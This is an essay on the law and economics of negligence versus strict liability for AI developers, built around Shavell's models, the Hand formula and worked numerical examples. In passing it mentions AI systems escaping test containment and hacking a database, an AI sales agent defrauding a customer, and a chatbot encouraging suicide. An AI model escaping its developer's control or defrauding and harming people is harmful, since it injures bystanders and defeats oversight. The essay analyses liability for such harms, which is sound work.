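# The economics of negligence and strict liability for AI developers

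## Two liability rules and how an AI developer meets them

Negligence and strict liability are the two main rules courts use to decide whether an injurer, which can be a person or a firm, must pay for the harm it caused. Under negligence, or fault liability, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays for harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. Both rules belong to tort law, which lets an injured person sue the injurer in a civil court, usually for money. The injured person doesn't need a contract with the injurer. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If a runaway AI agent wrecks a woman's computer, she can therefore sue the developer even if she never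 saw its terms of service.

Economists study the choice between the rules because the prospect of paying for accidents changes what firms do before anyone gets hurt. An AI developer, the firm that trains and releases a model, may test longer, add filters or hold a product back if it expects to pay. So may a deployer, the firm that uses the model in a product or service. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, sets out the criteria law and economics scholars use to judge each rule: how much precaution it induces, how much of the risky activity people then carry on, and how much they learn about the risks. These criteria matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because the possible losses are largest and people have the least experience with them.

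### What the injured person must prove

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, the judge alone generally decides whether a duty exists. Van der Merwe and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how the elements fit together. Researchers at an AI company test a new model's abilities by prompting it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines.

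Duty is easy to establish for injury to people and property, because the general duty of care covers both. The duty covers few other harms. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a careless developer whose AI sales agent defrauds a customer. It concludes that the customer has no negligence claim under existing doctrine, because negligence law protects people against purely financial loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

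Breach means that the company's conduct fell below due care, the level of care a court requires. In the worm case, the parties would argue over whether a careful laboratory would have isolated its test environment better.

Causation requires that the breach made a difference to the outcome and that the injury was of a foreseeable kind. Foreseeability matters most when a criminal misuses the model, because courts tend to release the defendant if it could not have foreseen the misuse. AI companies have weakened that defence by publicly warning about misuse. Proving that the breach made a difference may be harder for plaintiffs. If a thief uses an AI tool to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

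### The Hand formula and the economist's yardstick

The best-known test of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, in which Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving the vessel unattended. In January 1944 a tug's crew was working among tightly packed barges in New York harbour and adjusted the mooring lines of one group, which then broke adrift. One barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller holed her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been gone for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

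Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take those precautions is at fault if B is less than P times L. An attendant during daylight working hours would have cost little and the wartime harbour was dangerous, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand limited the ruling to those hours, leaving open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, and remarked that a bargee could not be expected to stay on the barge all the time.

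His three variables are still in use. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the primary factors in negligence as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). Courts seldom do the arithmetic and instead look at what comparable firms do and whether the defendant broke a safety statute. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that failure to follow industry standards counts strongly against a defendant.

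Because few precautions remove a risk entirely, economists compare the cost of each additional precaution with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might cause an accident costing $1 billion, an invented figure.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1.0% | $10 million | $10 million |
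| Testing | $2 million | 0.4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| Testing and monitoring | $5 million | 0.2% | $2 million | $7 million |

Testing costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. Monitoring costs a further $3 million and prevents only $2 million more, so omitting it is not negligent. Comparing their combined cost of $5 million with the $8 million of harm they prevent together would wrongly suggest that due care requires both. Due care in this example is testing alone, which also gives the lowest total of precaution costs and expected harm.

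Economists judge a liability rule by the total in the last column, which is the cost of care plus the cost of accidents. The best rule minimises that total, even if some accidents still happen. In the example, $4 million of expected harm remains after the developer takes due care. Victims bear this residual harm under negligence, and the developer bears it under strict liability. Much of the economic debate over the two rules starts from this difference, including the debate over activity levels, meaning how widely a developer deploys its model.

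Tort law has other aims, and the rules may rank differently on them. Under negligence, the victims of a careful developer get no compensation. This favours strict liability for anyone who cares mainly about compensation, unless liability insurance turns out to be an expensive way of getting money to injured people. One of the articles summarised on the page of the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to draft principles for courts, raises that objection.

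Corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer must repair the wrong done to the victim, gives a less definite answer. If the developer did everything it should have, there may be no wrong to repair, or exposing strangers to danger and then injuring them may itself be a wrong. Ramakrishnan, who regards justice between the parties as central to tort law, finds support for both views in legal doctrine and ordinary morality. He still compares the rules mostly by their social effects, partly because he thinks it plausible that preventing harm matters more than fairness between two litigants when the risk is something like a biological catastrophe. This approach is reasonable for the largest risks but less convincing when a chatbot has injured one person.

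### The forms of strict liability

Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove causation and harm but not breach. According to the model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, someone who engages in an activity such as blasting is liable "regardless of the amount of care used".

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, the American legal category to which this form of strict liability applies. Under the Restatement's test, as given in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching materials, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants developers to bear more of the cost of AI accidents, starts from the examples of dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger, and argues in *Your AI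 Breaks It?* that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

The requirement that the activity be uncommon is hard to apply to AI because only a few firms train frontier models, while many people use them. The outcome may depend on whether a court considers the activity to be training or use. Shavell (2024), an economist of accident law, calls the requirement a serious policy mistake in general because it exempts widespread dangers, and he would keep only the test of dangerousness. Judicial practice is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands.

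The other main form concerns products with manufacturing defects, which are departures from the product's own design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. The manufacturer pays for the resulting injury however good its quality control was, partly because a customer can hardly find out what went wrong inside the factory. AI models fit this category badly. Users of a given release generally share one set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so when a chatbot encourages a suicide, the cause is rarely a faulty copy. Ramakrishnan thinks that such flaws, though serious, probably do not count as manufacturing defects.

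That leaves design defects, where every unit is as the maker intended and the plaintiff says the design itself is unsafe. Lawyers file these claims under "strict" product liability too, but the label is misleading because, according to the commentary *Restatement Third, Torts*, the overwhelming majority of courts decide them by weighing risk against utility, a test that comes from negligence. The Restatement also requires the plaintiff in most cases to show that a safer, reasonable alternative design was available at the time of sale, which is close to asking whether B was less than PL. The older and more demanding test asked whether the product was as safe as consumers expected. Clune (2024) defends that test in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* but acknowledges that about half the states have eliminated or restricted it.

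If a court declares a chatbot a "product," the main change in many states would be that the jury examines the finished model instead of the developer's conduct in building it. The ruling alone would not make the developer strictly liable for everything the chatbot does.

### Where developers take risks

AI developers can injure people before they sell anything. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI, points out that danger arises during development, for example if a system escapes its developer's control or someone steals it.

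The first risky choices come in training. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the desired ones, and nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand. Developers then improve the model with further training and connect it to tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. They have to test the model to find out what it can do, and the tests can miss some abilities. Ramakrishnan notes that a little extra tuning or supporting software often raises a model's performance considerably, sometimes only after release.

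The next stage is internal use, when developers run their newest models inside the firm, mainly to speed up their own research. The worm that escaped from a test environment was a hypothetical in 2024, but Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database. The model had not been sold or released. Thieves could also copy the weights at this stage, which would give them the model.

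In a closed release, users reach the model through a website or a programming interface while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can then watch for suspicious requests, correct bad behaviour and cut off users. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People with modest technical skill can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. The benefits of open release include letting outside researchers study the model's inner workings and reducing the dominance of a few large firms. But it removes most of the later precautions that the Hand formula would weigh, so the developer has to take nearly all its care before release.

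Structured and staged release fall between the two, giving some users more access, or earlier access, than others. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave organizations responsible for critical infrastructure access to a powerful model before the wider public. Whatever the form of release, the developer also decides how many people may use the model, for which purposes and with which tools. Each choice changes how much harm an undetected flaw can do.

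### Which rule applies now

Negligence is the default in the United States, and Ramakrishnan describes it as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. It is unsettled whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software in general is a product or a service. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object. Even if courts clearly ruled that AI models are products, product liability would not cover harm from internal use, stolen weights or many open releases, because it applies to commercial sale or distribution. Negligence can cover all of these harms.

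Scholars disagree about whether negligence should remain the default. Most who have written on AI liability favour a stricter rule, though much of that writing predates general-purpose models and was about self-driving cars or medical devices. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with amendments. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the type of harm. The American Law Institute chose to draft principles rather than a restatement because, as its reporter Mark Geistfeld said in 2024, there were not yet enough decided cases to restate.

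### Four kinds of evidence

With so few decided cases, the argument over which rule would make AI developers behave better draws on four kinds of evidence. Formal models derive what a cost-minimising firm would do under each rule. They can show the direction of a rule's effect and the assumptions it depends on, but not the size of the effect on an actual company. Laboratory experiments give volunteers real money and an artificial accident risk to test whether people respond to liability as the models predict, but the volunteers are individuals, not companies. Field studies from other industries record what doctors or manufacturers did when the law changed, though it is unclear how far AI firms resemble them. AI's own lawsuits, insurance policies and statutes are the only direct evidence about AI developers, and that record is short. For now, most claims about how liability would change an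 AI developer's behaviour rest on the models.

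## How much care and how much deployment

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules, and most later economic work builds on that comparison. In the model, an injurer chooses how much care to take each time it carries out an activity, and how much of the activity to carry out, which is its activity level. A driver, for example, chooses how attentively to drive and how many miles to cover. Both choices affect the number of accidents. Even a careful driver who covers twice the distance will injure about twice as many people.

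### The unilateral accident model

Shavell begins with unilateral accidents, which only the injurer can prevent, such as a water main that bursts and floods someone's basement. In the case closest to AI, the injurer is a firm selling a product in a competitive market, and the victims are strangers who neither buy from it nor work for it.

Let x be the care the firm takes with each unit it sells, and y the number of units. Each unit costs c(x) to supply, which rises with care, and causes expected harm of h(x), which falls with care. Customers get total benefits of b(y) from what they buy. The net gain to society is then:

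W = b(y) − y × [c(x) + h(x)]

The best level of care, e, minimizes c(x) + h(x) and is the same however many units the firm sells. Sales should continue until the benefit of one more unit falls to c(e) + h(e).

Under strict liability the firm pays both its own costs and the expected harm, c(x) + h(x) per unit at care level x, so it chooses e, the level that minimizes the sum. Competition pushes the price down to c(e) + h(e), and customers buy only units worth at least that much to them. Care and sales are therefore both efficient.

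Suppose the courts apply negligence and set due care at e. A firm that takes care e pays only c(e). A firm that takes less is in breach and pays c(x) + h(x), which is at least c(e) + h(e) and so more than c(e). Taking more care than e would add cost and save nothing, so the firm takes exactly due care. Shavell credits this result to the economist John Brown's work of 1973. But the price is then only c(e), which leaves out the residual harm h(e) to strangers, so customers buy some units whose benefits are less than c(e) + h(e). In Shavell's illustration, careful taxi drivers who don't pay for the pedestrians they hit charge low fares, so people take too many rides and taxis hit too many pedestrians.

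This derivation assumes that courts measure care accurately, lawsuits cost nothing, every victim collects, and the firm can always pay. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The model is still useful because it isolates a problem with negligence that would remain even if courts made no mistakes.

### Seven blocks of deployment

Suppose a developer can offer a model in successive blocks of ten million users, starting with the customers who value it most. The developer earns $75 million from the first block, then $60 million, $45 million, $35 million, $25 million, $15 million and $5 million from the blocks that follow. Care costs $10 million a block and cuts the expected harm to strangers in each block from $50 million to $20 million. These figures are invented and leave out any benefits to people who don't pay for the model.

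| Block | Earnings ($m) | Left after care ($m) | Left after care and residual harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 65 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 35 | 15 |
| 4 | 35 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | −5 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | −15 |
| 7 | 5 | −5 | −25 |

Care is worth taking on every block because it costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm. The developer takes care under both rules, since it would otherwise owe $50 million a block in damages. With care, it pays $30 million a block under strict liability and $10 million under negligence. It therefore deploys six blocks under negligence (third column) but only four under strict liability (last column).

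| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks deployed | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Earnings ($m) | 260 | 255 | 215 |
| Cost of care ($m) | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Expected harm ($m) | 350 | 120 | 80 |
| Net gain to society ($m) | −90 | 75 | 95 |

Strict liability produces a larger net gain than negligence, which produces a larger one than no liability. Shavell proves the same ranking for accidents between strangers. Most of the improvement here comes from care. Negligence raises the net gain by $165 million compared with no liability, and strict liability adds another $20 million by removing the fifth and sixth blocks. But the developer's own profit falls from $195 million under negligence to $95 million under strict liability, mainly because it now pays for harm that victims used to bear. It would therefore have reason to oppose strict liability even though society gains.

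The gap between the rules depends on how much harm remains after due care. If care cut the expected harm to $2 million a block, a strictly liable developer would pay $12 million a block and deploy six blocks, the same number as under negligence. The activity-level argument for strict liability therefore matters only for technologies that stay dangerous even when developers take due care, and people disagree about whether frontier AI is one of them.

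A court limited to negligence could recover some of the difference by demanding more care than is efficient. Suppose an extra precaution costs $6 million a block and prevents $5 million of harm. A developer that skips it is not negligent under the Hand formula. But if the court required it anyway, care would cost $16 million a block, the sixth block would no longer be profitable, and the net gain would rise from $75 million to $85 million. Shavell shows, under fairly weak assumptions, that when courts can't control the activity level, the best standard of due care is higher than the efficient level of care, so courts that follow the Hand formula closely will set the standard too low.

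### Why courts rarely judge a whole activity

The problem would disappear if due care included the number of blocks. The developer would then be negligent for deploying the fifth block and would have to pay for the harm it caused. Shavell explains that courts don't do this because they lack the information. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and they might struggle even to find out how many miles the defendant had driven. To find the developer negligent for deploying the fifth block, a court would need to know that the block was worth $25 million to its users. Under strict liability the court only has to establish that the developer caused the harm and how large it was, because the developer itself weighs the expected harm against the value of deployment.

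Shavell also cites the economist Mitchell Polinsky's point that even if courts could set the right output for each firm, too many firms might enter the market. Five AI developers could each deploy a reasonable amount and together deploy too much, and a lawsuit against one of them is poorly suited to determining that.

Courts do sometimes judge whether someone should have engaged in an activity when the answer is obvious. Under the doctrine of "coming to the nuisance", someone who moves in next to a noisy factory and then sues over the noise may lose because they chose to move there. Shavell takes this as a sign that courts leave activity levels out of due care for practical reasons, not on principle. He accordingly defines the activity level loosely, since any decision that courts leave out of due care, including how much a firm spends on safety research, has the same effect.

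### The uncommon-activity requirement

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is the obvious remedy, but the activity must also be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, bases his objection to this condition on the incentives of each firm. If strict liability would persuade a blasting firm to train its staff better and blast less often, it would do so whether the firm was the only one in town or one of fifty. Commonness makes the case for strict liability stronger, because a common danger injures more people. Suppose that keeping poisonous snakes is as dangerous to the neighbours as driving is to cyclists. Society would do better to exempt the few snake owners from strict liability than the millions of drivers, and American law does the reverse. (Shavell would exempt neither.)

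The requirement also excludes more activities than its wording suggests. Courts have found operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and setting off firework displays to be common. The Restatement treats an activity as common if a large fraction of the community engages in it or if it is pervasive in the community, so running the gas pipes under a town can qualify even when a single company does it.

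Shavell found no country other than the United States that limits strict liability to uncommon activities. In an English case about a tannery that had polluted Cambridge's water supply, the House of Lords found the tannery not liable because it could not have foreseen the pollution, but said that the chemical's common use in the industry would not have excused it. French courts built their broad form of strict liability partly on a 1930 case in which a delivery truck struck a girl, and driving is a very common activity. Shavell traces the American rule to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938. They were supposed to summarise existing law, but he thinks they invented the requirement, perhaps as a convenient way to limit strict liability.

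The usual defence of the requirement is that strict liability would discourage useful activities. Shavell answers that it discourages only activity that does more harm than good. In the deployment example, the first four blocks go ahead under either rule, and the two that strict liability removes cause more harm than benefit. This answer is convincing if the developer's earnings reflect the whole benefit of the model, which they may not. If they don't, Shavell proposes a subsidy, and it's hard to see how asking whether an activity is common would help.

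His formal argument assumes that making one firm liable affects only that firm and the people it might injure. AI developers compete for the same customers, so holding one liable could push its users towards another. That would be a reason to treat developers alike, but it doesn't support a test based on how many developers there are.

The breadth of "common" matters for AI because it undermines the argument that training frontier models is uncommon when only a few firms do it. A chatbot that most offices use is more like the gas network than like blasting. A developer could plausibly argue that its activity has become pervasive, and this defence would get stronger as more people were exposed to the risk.

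A legislature could spare courts the question of common usage by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has drafted a model state bill that does this for the development, training and release of a frontier model. The bill imposes strict liability only for catastrophic harm and leaves the rest to other law, so a developer would be strictly liable for only part of the residual harm. Suppose catastrophes accounted for $12 million of the $20 million of residual harm in each block, and negligence governed everything else. The developer's cost would be $22 million a block, and it would deploy five blocks, one more than is best and one fewer than under negligence alone.

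### Weil and Ramakrishnan on the decision to release

If common usage or judicial caution keeps AI out of the abnormally dangerous category, it matters a great deal whether negligence can influence activity levels more than the model assumes. Two law professors have been arguing about this since 2024. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung had suggested that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrived. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central policy problem.

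When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court deciding negligence asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, has doubts about negligence because he expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. He thinks they will check whether the company used established safety practices, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe.

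Weil gives the example of a model that could help someone launch a serious cyberattack. The developer applies the best safeguards available, but an attacker still shuts down a city's power grid. Weil thinks the responsible course may have been to hold the model back until the safeguards improved. In a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan quotes, he adds that when harm comes from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take, so a negligence claim has no basis.

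Ramakrishnan considers this wrong for two reasons. The first is that releasing a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously can count either as too much of an activity (too many releases) or as carelessness in developing and releasing models. He finds the second description more natural, and cites a 1992 article by Stephen Gilles to show that many risky decisions fit either label. This is close to Shavell's view that the activity level is whatever courts leave out of the standard of care.

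His other reason is that courts have found fault with whole activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company violates its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't do so without substantial risk to others.

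Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes throw such claims out, partly from deference to social norms. People accept that drivers may take the scenic route, even though it puts a few more pedestrians at risk. He doubts that they accept releasing an AI system that might behave dangerously in ways its maker can't control. Jurors get broad instructions about reasonable care that don't mention activity levels. He thinks a developer who told them the harm had been impossible to prevent would invite punitive damages.

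### Whether to release at all

Ramakrishnan's reply is strongest when the question is whether the developer should have released the model at all. If each block in the deployment example instead caused $110 million of expected harm without care and $80 million with it, care would still be worth taking, but even the first block would cost $90 million in care and harm and earn only $75 million. Strict liability would then lead the developer to make the right choice, which is not to release the model.

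Weil worries that under negligence the developer will take due care, deploy six blocks and cause $480 million of expected harm. A court that followed *Lance* could instead treat the release as the breach. Withholding the model would have cost the developer $195 million in profit, far less than the harm it would have prevented, so applying the Hand formula to the release gives the right answer. The court wouldn't need to know what each block was worth. Postponing a release until better safeguards exist is also a precaution that a careful company might take and a jury can understand. A court could treat Weil's power-grid case the same way, since the missing precaution is the one he recommends himself.

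It is harder to say how often a court would do this. The standard in *Lance* covers a drug that is too harmful for anyone, whereas a frontier model may help many millions of people and still carry a small chance of disaster. The cricket club won in *Bolton* because balls seldom left the ground and the risk to passers-by was very small, so the case is a weak precedent for plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan himself cites a comment in the Restatement that allows courts to rule out a duty when the plaintiff complains only that the defendant manufactured the product.

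He also points out that in the lawsuits he has examined over dangerous model behaviour, no developer has argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. They have all said that they took reasonable precautions. This is weaker support than it looks, because Weil expects that defence to succeed, and if a jury accepts it, the victim bears the loss.

Truly unforeseeable behaviour would defeat most negligence claims, and strict liability doesn't fully solve that problem. The Restatement's test for an abnormally dangerous activity requires a foreseeable risk, and Weil describes strict liability as covering foreseeable harms that arise from the dangerous nature of the activity. Strict liability, his preferred rule, has an advantage when everyone knew that something might go wrong but nobody could have said what. A negligence plaintiff would then have to persuade the jury that this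 general risk was large enough to make the release unreasonable, while a strict liability plaintiff would not.

### How many users, queries and agents

The reply is much less convincing when releasing a model is reasonable and the only question is how widely to deploy it. In the original example, withholding the model would cost $195 million in profit and prevent $120 million of harm, so a jury should find the release reasonable. If the developer then deploys two blocks too many, neither *Lance* nor *Bolton* covers the excess, because both concern whether to do something at all. The extra blocks are like the scenic route, which Ramakrishnan agrees courts do not review.

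Suppose a court nevertheless held that the developer should have stopped at four blocks. Because a breach must cause the injury, only people injured through the fifth and sixth blocks could recover. This would deter the developer, since the fifth block would cost it $30 million and earn $25 million. But someone would have to show which users belonged to the fifth block. If the extra users resemble the earlier ones except that they value the model less, evidence at trial is unlikely to identify them.

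Courts have a better chance of judging a decision about quantity when it is also a decision about the kind of use. A developer might open its chatbot to children, let agents make purchases without human approval, or lift its limits on questions about dangerous pathogens. Each increases use, and a plaintiff can describe each as a specific careless choice. Offering a new model to a hundred million people on the first day, when a trial with one million would have exposed the fault, would also ordinarily be called a failure of care. Ramakrishnan's point about labels is sound for decisions like these, but it doesn't extend to the next ten million ordinary queries, or to a business that runs fifty copies of an agent where it used to run five.

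Strict liability would limit growth in use only if the cost reached the people who decide how much to use. Shavell expects strictly liable motorists to drive less partly because insurance premiums often depend on mileage. A developer that charges by the query could raise its price by the expected harm of a query, and customers would drop their least valuable queries. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee would raise the fee. Some people would then cancel, but those who stayed would pay nothing extra to run another agent. To get the full effect, the developer would have to meter use or cap it.

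It also matters whether the harm grows with use. Shavell assumes for simplicity that doubling the activity doubles the expected harm. This approximation is reasonable for agents that occasionally damage other people's computers, but poor for model weights that anyone can download, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm, and for a system that escapes during internal testing, before it has any customers. These are among the cases that worry Weil most. The important decision in them is whether to train, test or publish, and a court can at least consider that decision under negligence. The activity-level argument for strict liability is stronger for the smaller, more frequent injuries that accumulate as deployment expands.

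## When users, deployers and victims can also prevent harm

Many AI accidents are bilateral, meaning that the victim or user can help prevent them. A company that lets an AI agent handle its orders can keep backups and have an employee approve large purchases. Someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice can hang up and ring the relative. Strict liability did better than negligence when only the developer could prevent harm, but it can weaken the incentive to take precautions like these.

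### Full compensation and the careless customer

Suppose each block in the deployment example is now one large business running the developer's agent, and the business itself bears the harm when the agent deletes its records or orders the wrong goods. The developer still spends $10 million a block on care, which leaves $20 million of expected harm. The business can cut that to $10 million by spending $3 million on backups and human checks.

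Under negligence, the business buys these safeguards. The developer has taken due care and owes nothing, so the business bears the remaining harm, and paying $13 million in all is better than losing $20 million. Under strict liability without a defence, the developer reimburses every loss, so the business gains nothing from backups and doesn't pay for them. (Real damages seldom cover all the disruption, so a real business would probably take some care.)

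The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer owes nothing if the victim failed to take due care. The business then buys the safeguards, because they cost $3 million and the developer pays for any harm that still occurs, whereas without them the business bears the full $20 million itself.

| Rule ($m per block) | Safeguards | Expected harm | Business pays | Developer pays | Total cost |
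|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 3 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Strict liability, no defence | 0 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict liability with the defence | 3 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

Brown proved the general result in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). If courts set due care correctly, both negligence and strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence lead both sides to take the best level of care, because neither can gain by being careless while the other is careful. Shavell, in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), shows that the same holds under comparative negligence, which splits the loss when both sides are at fault. How the loss is split doesn't affect their choices, since each side expects the other to be careful. The contributory negligence defence is so standard that Shavell elsewhere uses "strict liability" to mean strict liability with that defence.

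However, the defence requires the court to decide what a careful customer would have done, and there is little settled practice on how closely a business should supervise an agent. A developer facing a large claim would have good reason to argue that the customer should have checked more, so part of the dispute about fault would move from the developer's conduct to the customer's.

### Why no rule controls both sides' activity

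Injurers and victims choose how much of an activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it. In Shavell's model of drivers and pedestrians, expected harm is z × t × p × h, where z is the miles driven, t the miles walked, p the chance of an accident when both sides are careful, and h the harm. Each extra mile driven adds t × p × h of expected harm, and each extra mile walked adds z × p × h. Each group will take the harm from its extra miles into account only if it bears the accident losses, but the two groups can't both bear the full loss.

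Under negligence, people therefore drive too much, and under strict liability with the defence, they walk too much. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right. The choice between the two rules depends on whose activity is more important to restrain. In *Loss-Sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (2014), Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi explore splitting the loss between an injurer and a victim who were both careful. But Li, Faure and Havu note in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (2022) that sharing the loss doesn't achieve the best outcome either.

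The problem disappears if the injurer pays the state and the victim bears the loss without compensation, because each then faces the full cost. But victims who can't collect anything have little reason to sue, and few people would think it fair to leave them with the loss. Combining a negligence rule with a tax on the injurer's activity would also work, if the state could set the tax correctly.

For AI agents, the customer's activity can matter as much as the developer's. Shavell gives the example of a power lawn mower, whose owner decides how often to mow as well as how carefully. An owner who is compensated for every injury has no reason to mow less often. Likewise, a business that pays a flat subscription and is compensated for every error has no reason to run its agent less. Under negligence, the business bears its own losses and will run the agent only when the work is worth the risk.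 The activity-level argument, which favoured strict liability when the harm fell on strangers, can therefore favour negligence when the harm falls on the user.

### What price and contract can do for customers

Unlike strangers, customers can protect themselves by choosing whom to buy from. Shavell calls the price plus the accident losses a customer expects to bear the "full" price. If diners knew how likely each restaurant was to poison them, they would choose the one with the lowest full price, and restaurants would take care even without liability. If diners know only the average risk, a careful restaurant can't charge more for being careful, so liability is needed, and either negligence or strict liability works. If they misjudge the average risk, only strict liability leads them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the expected harm.

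Many AI customers are probably in this last position. Suppose that the business in the example thinks the agent is only a fifth as dangerous as it is. Under negligence, it expects to lose $4 million without safeguards and thinks that spending $3 million on them would save only $2 million, so it doesn't buy them. It also buys too many agents. The sixth block is worth $15 million to the business, which would pay up to $11 million for it after subtracting the $4 million it expects to lose. The developer's care costs $10 million, so the sale goes ahead even though the block's true cost is $30 million.

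Strict liability with the defence corrects both mistakes. The business expects to bear $4 million of uncompensated losses if it skips the safeguards, which is still more than their $3 million cost. The developer must charge at least $20 million to cover its care and the damages it expects to pay, so the business doesn't buy a sixth block worth $15 million. The rule works here because the business loses all compensation if it's careless. But a customer who thought the agent was perfectly safe would still skip the safeguards.

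Money also can't repair every loss. Shavell points out that diners who underestimate a risk of death will eat out too often even under strict liability, because compensation can't restore their lives. Likewise, someone in a mental health crisis who underestimates the risk of death from relying on a chatbot will rely on it too much. Warranties won't help much either, because people who think a product is safe won't pay extra for one, as Shavell notes. The customers who most need this protection are therefore the least likely to buy it.

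Bystanders can't compare prices or negotiate a contract. If the agent harms people outside the business, for example by sending their medical records to the wrong address, the contributory negligence defence doesn't apply because the victims did nothing careless. A strictly liable developer therefore pays them in full, and the business that skipped the safeguards pays nothing unless the law makes it liable some other way.

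### Manufacturer residual liability

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability for harm caused by a robot's decisions, such as when a surgical robot mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour. The operator, meaning the person using the robot, pays if only the operator was negligent, and the victim bears the loss if only the victim was negligent. If both were negligent, the loss falls on one or both of them, depending on which version of negligence applies. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

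Suppose the $20 million of harm in each block falls on bystanders. A business that skips the $3 million of safeguards is negligent and pays the $20 million. If it buys the safeguards, the developer pays for the remaining $10 million of harm. Both the business and the developer therefore take care, and the total cost is $23 million, the lowest available.

The rule has four purposes. One is to encourage operators and victims to take care, which it does in the same way as ordinary negligence. Another is to encourage safety research, which the paper treats as a durable precaution because once a manufacturer finds a safer algorithm, every robot can use it. Let r be research spending, w the operator's use of the robot, z the victim's activity, p the chance of an accident and L the loss. Expected harm is (w × z ÷ r) × p × L. A manufacturer that pays for this harm will spend on research until another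 dollar prevents only one dollar of expected harm, which is when r equals the square root of w × z × p × L. If use doubles and everything else stays the same, the best research budget rises by about 41 percent.

Guerra and colleagues doubt that negligence could achieve this, because courts can't tell what safety advances a manufacturer should have made. An earlier draft, *Liability for Robots* (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car that has no data showing that a stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street at weekends. Leaving out such a detail isn't a design defect under ordinary product liability. But a manufacturer that pays for the accident has a reason to build cars that collect such information and share it with one another.

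The third purpose is to limit how much operators use their robots. Careful operators owe no damages, so by itself the rule encourages them to use robots too much. Robots can record their own use, so the manufacturer can correct this by charging a fee for each use equal to the expected damages. The last purpose is to encourage the adoption of safer robots. Manufacturers keep paying for accidents caused by old models, so they have a reason to update them, lease robots instead of selling them, or set expiry dates. They also have a reason to install decision logs, because proof that the operator was careless frees them from liability. Victims could rarely obtain that evidence themselves when the machine is complicated.

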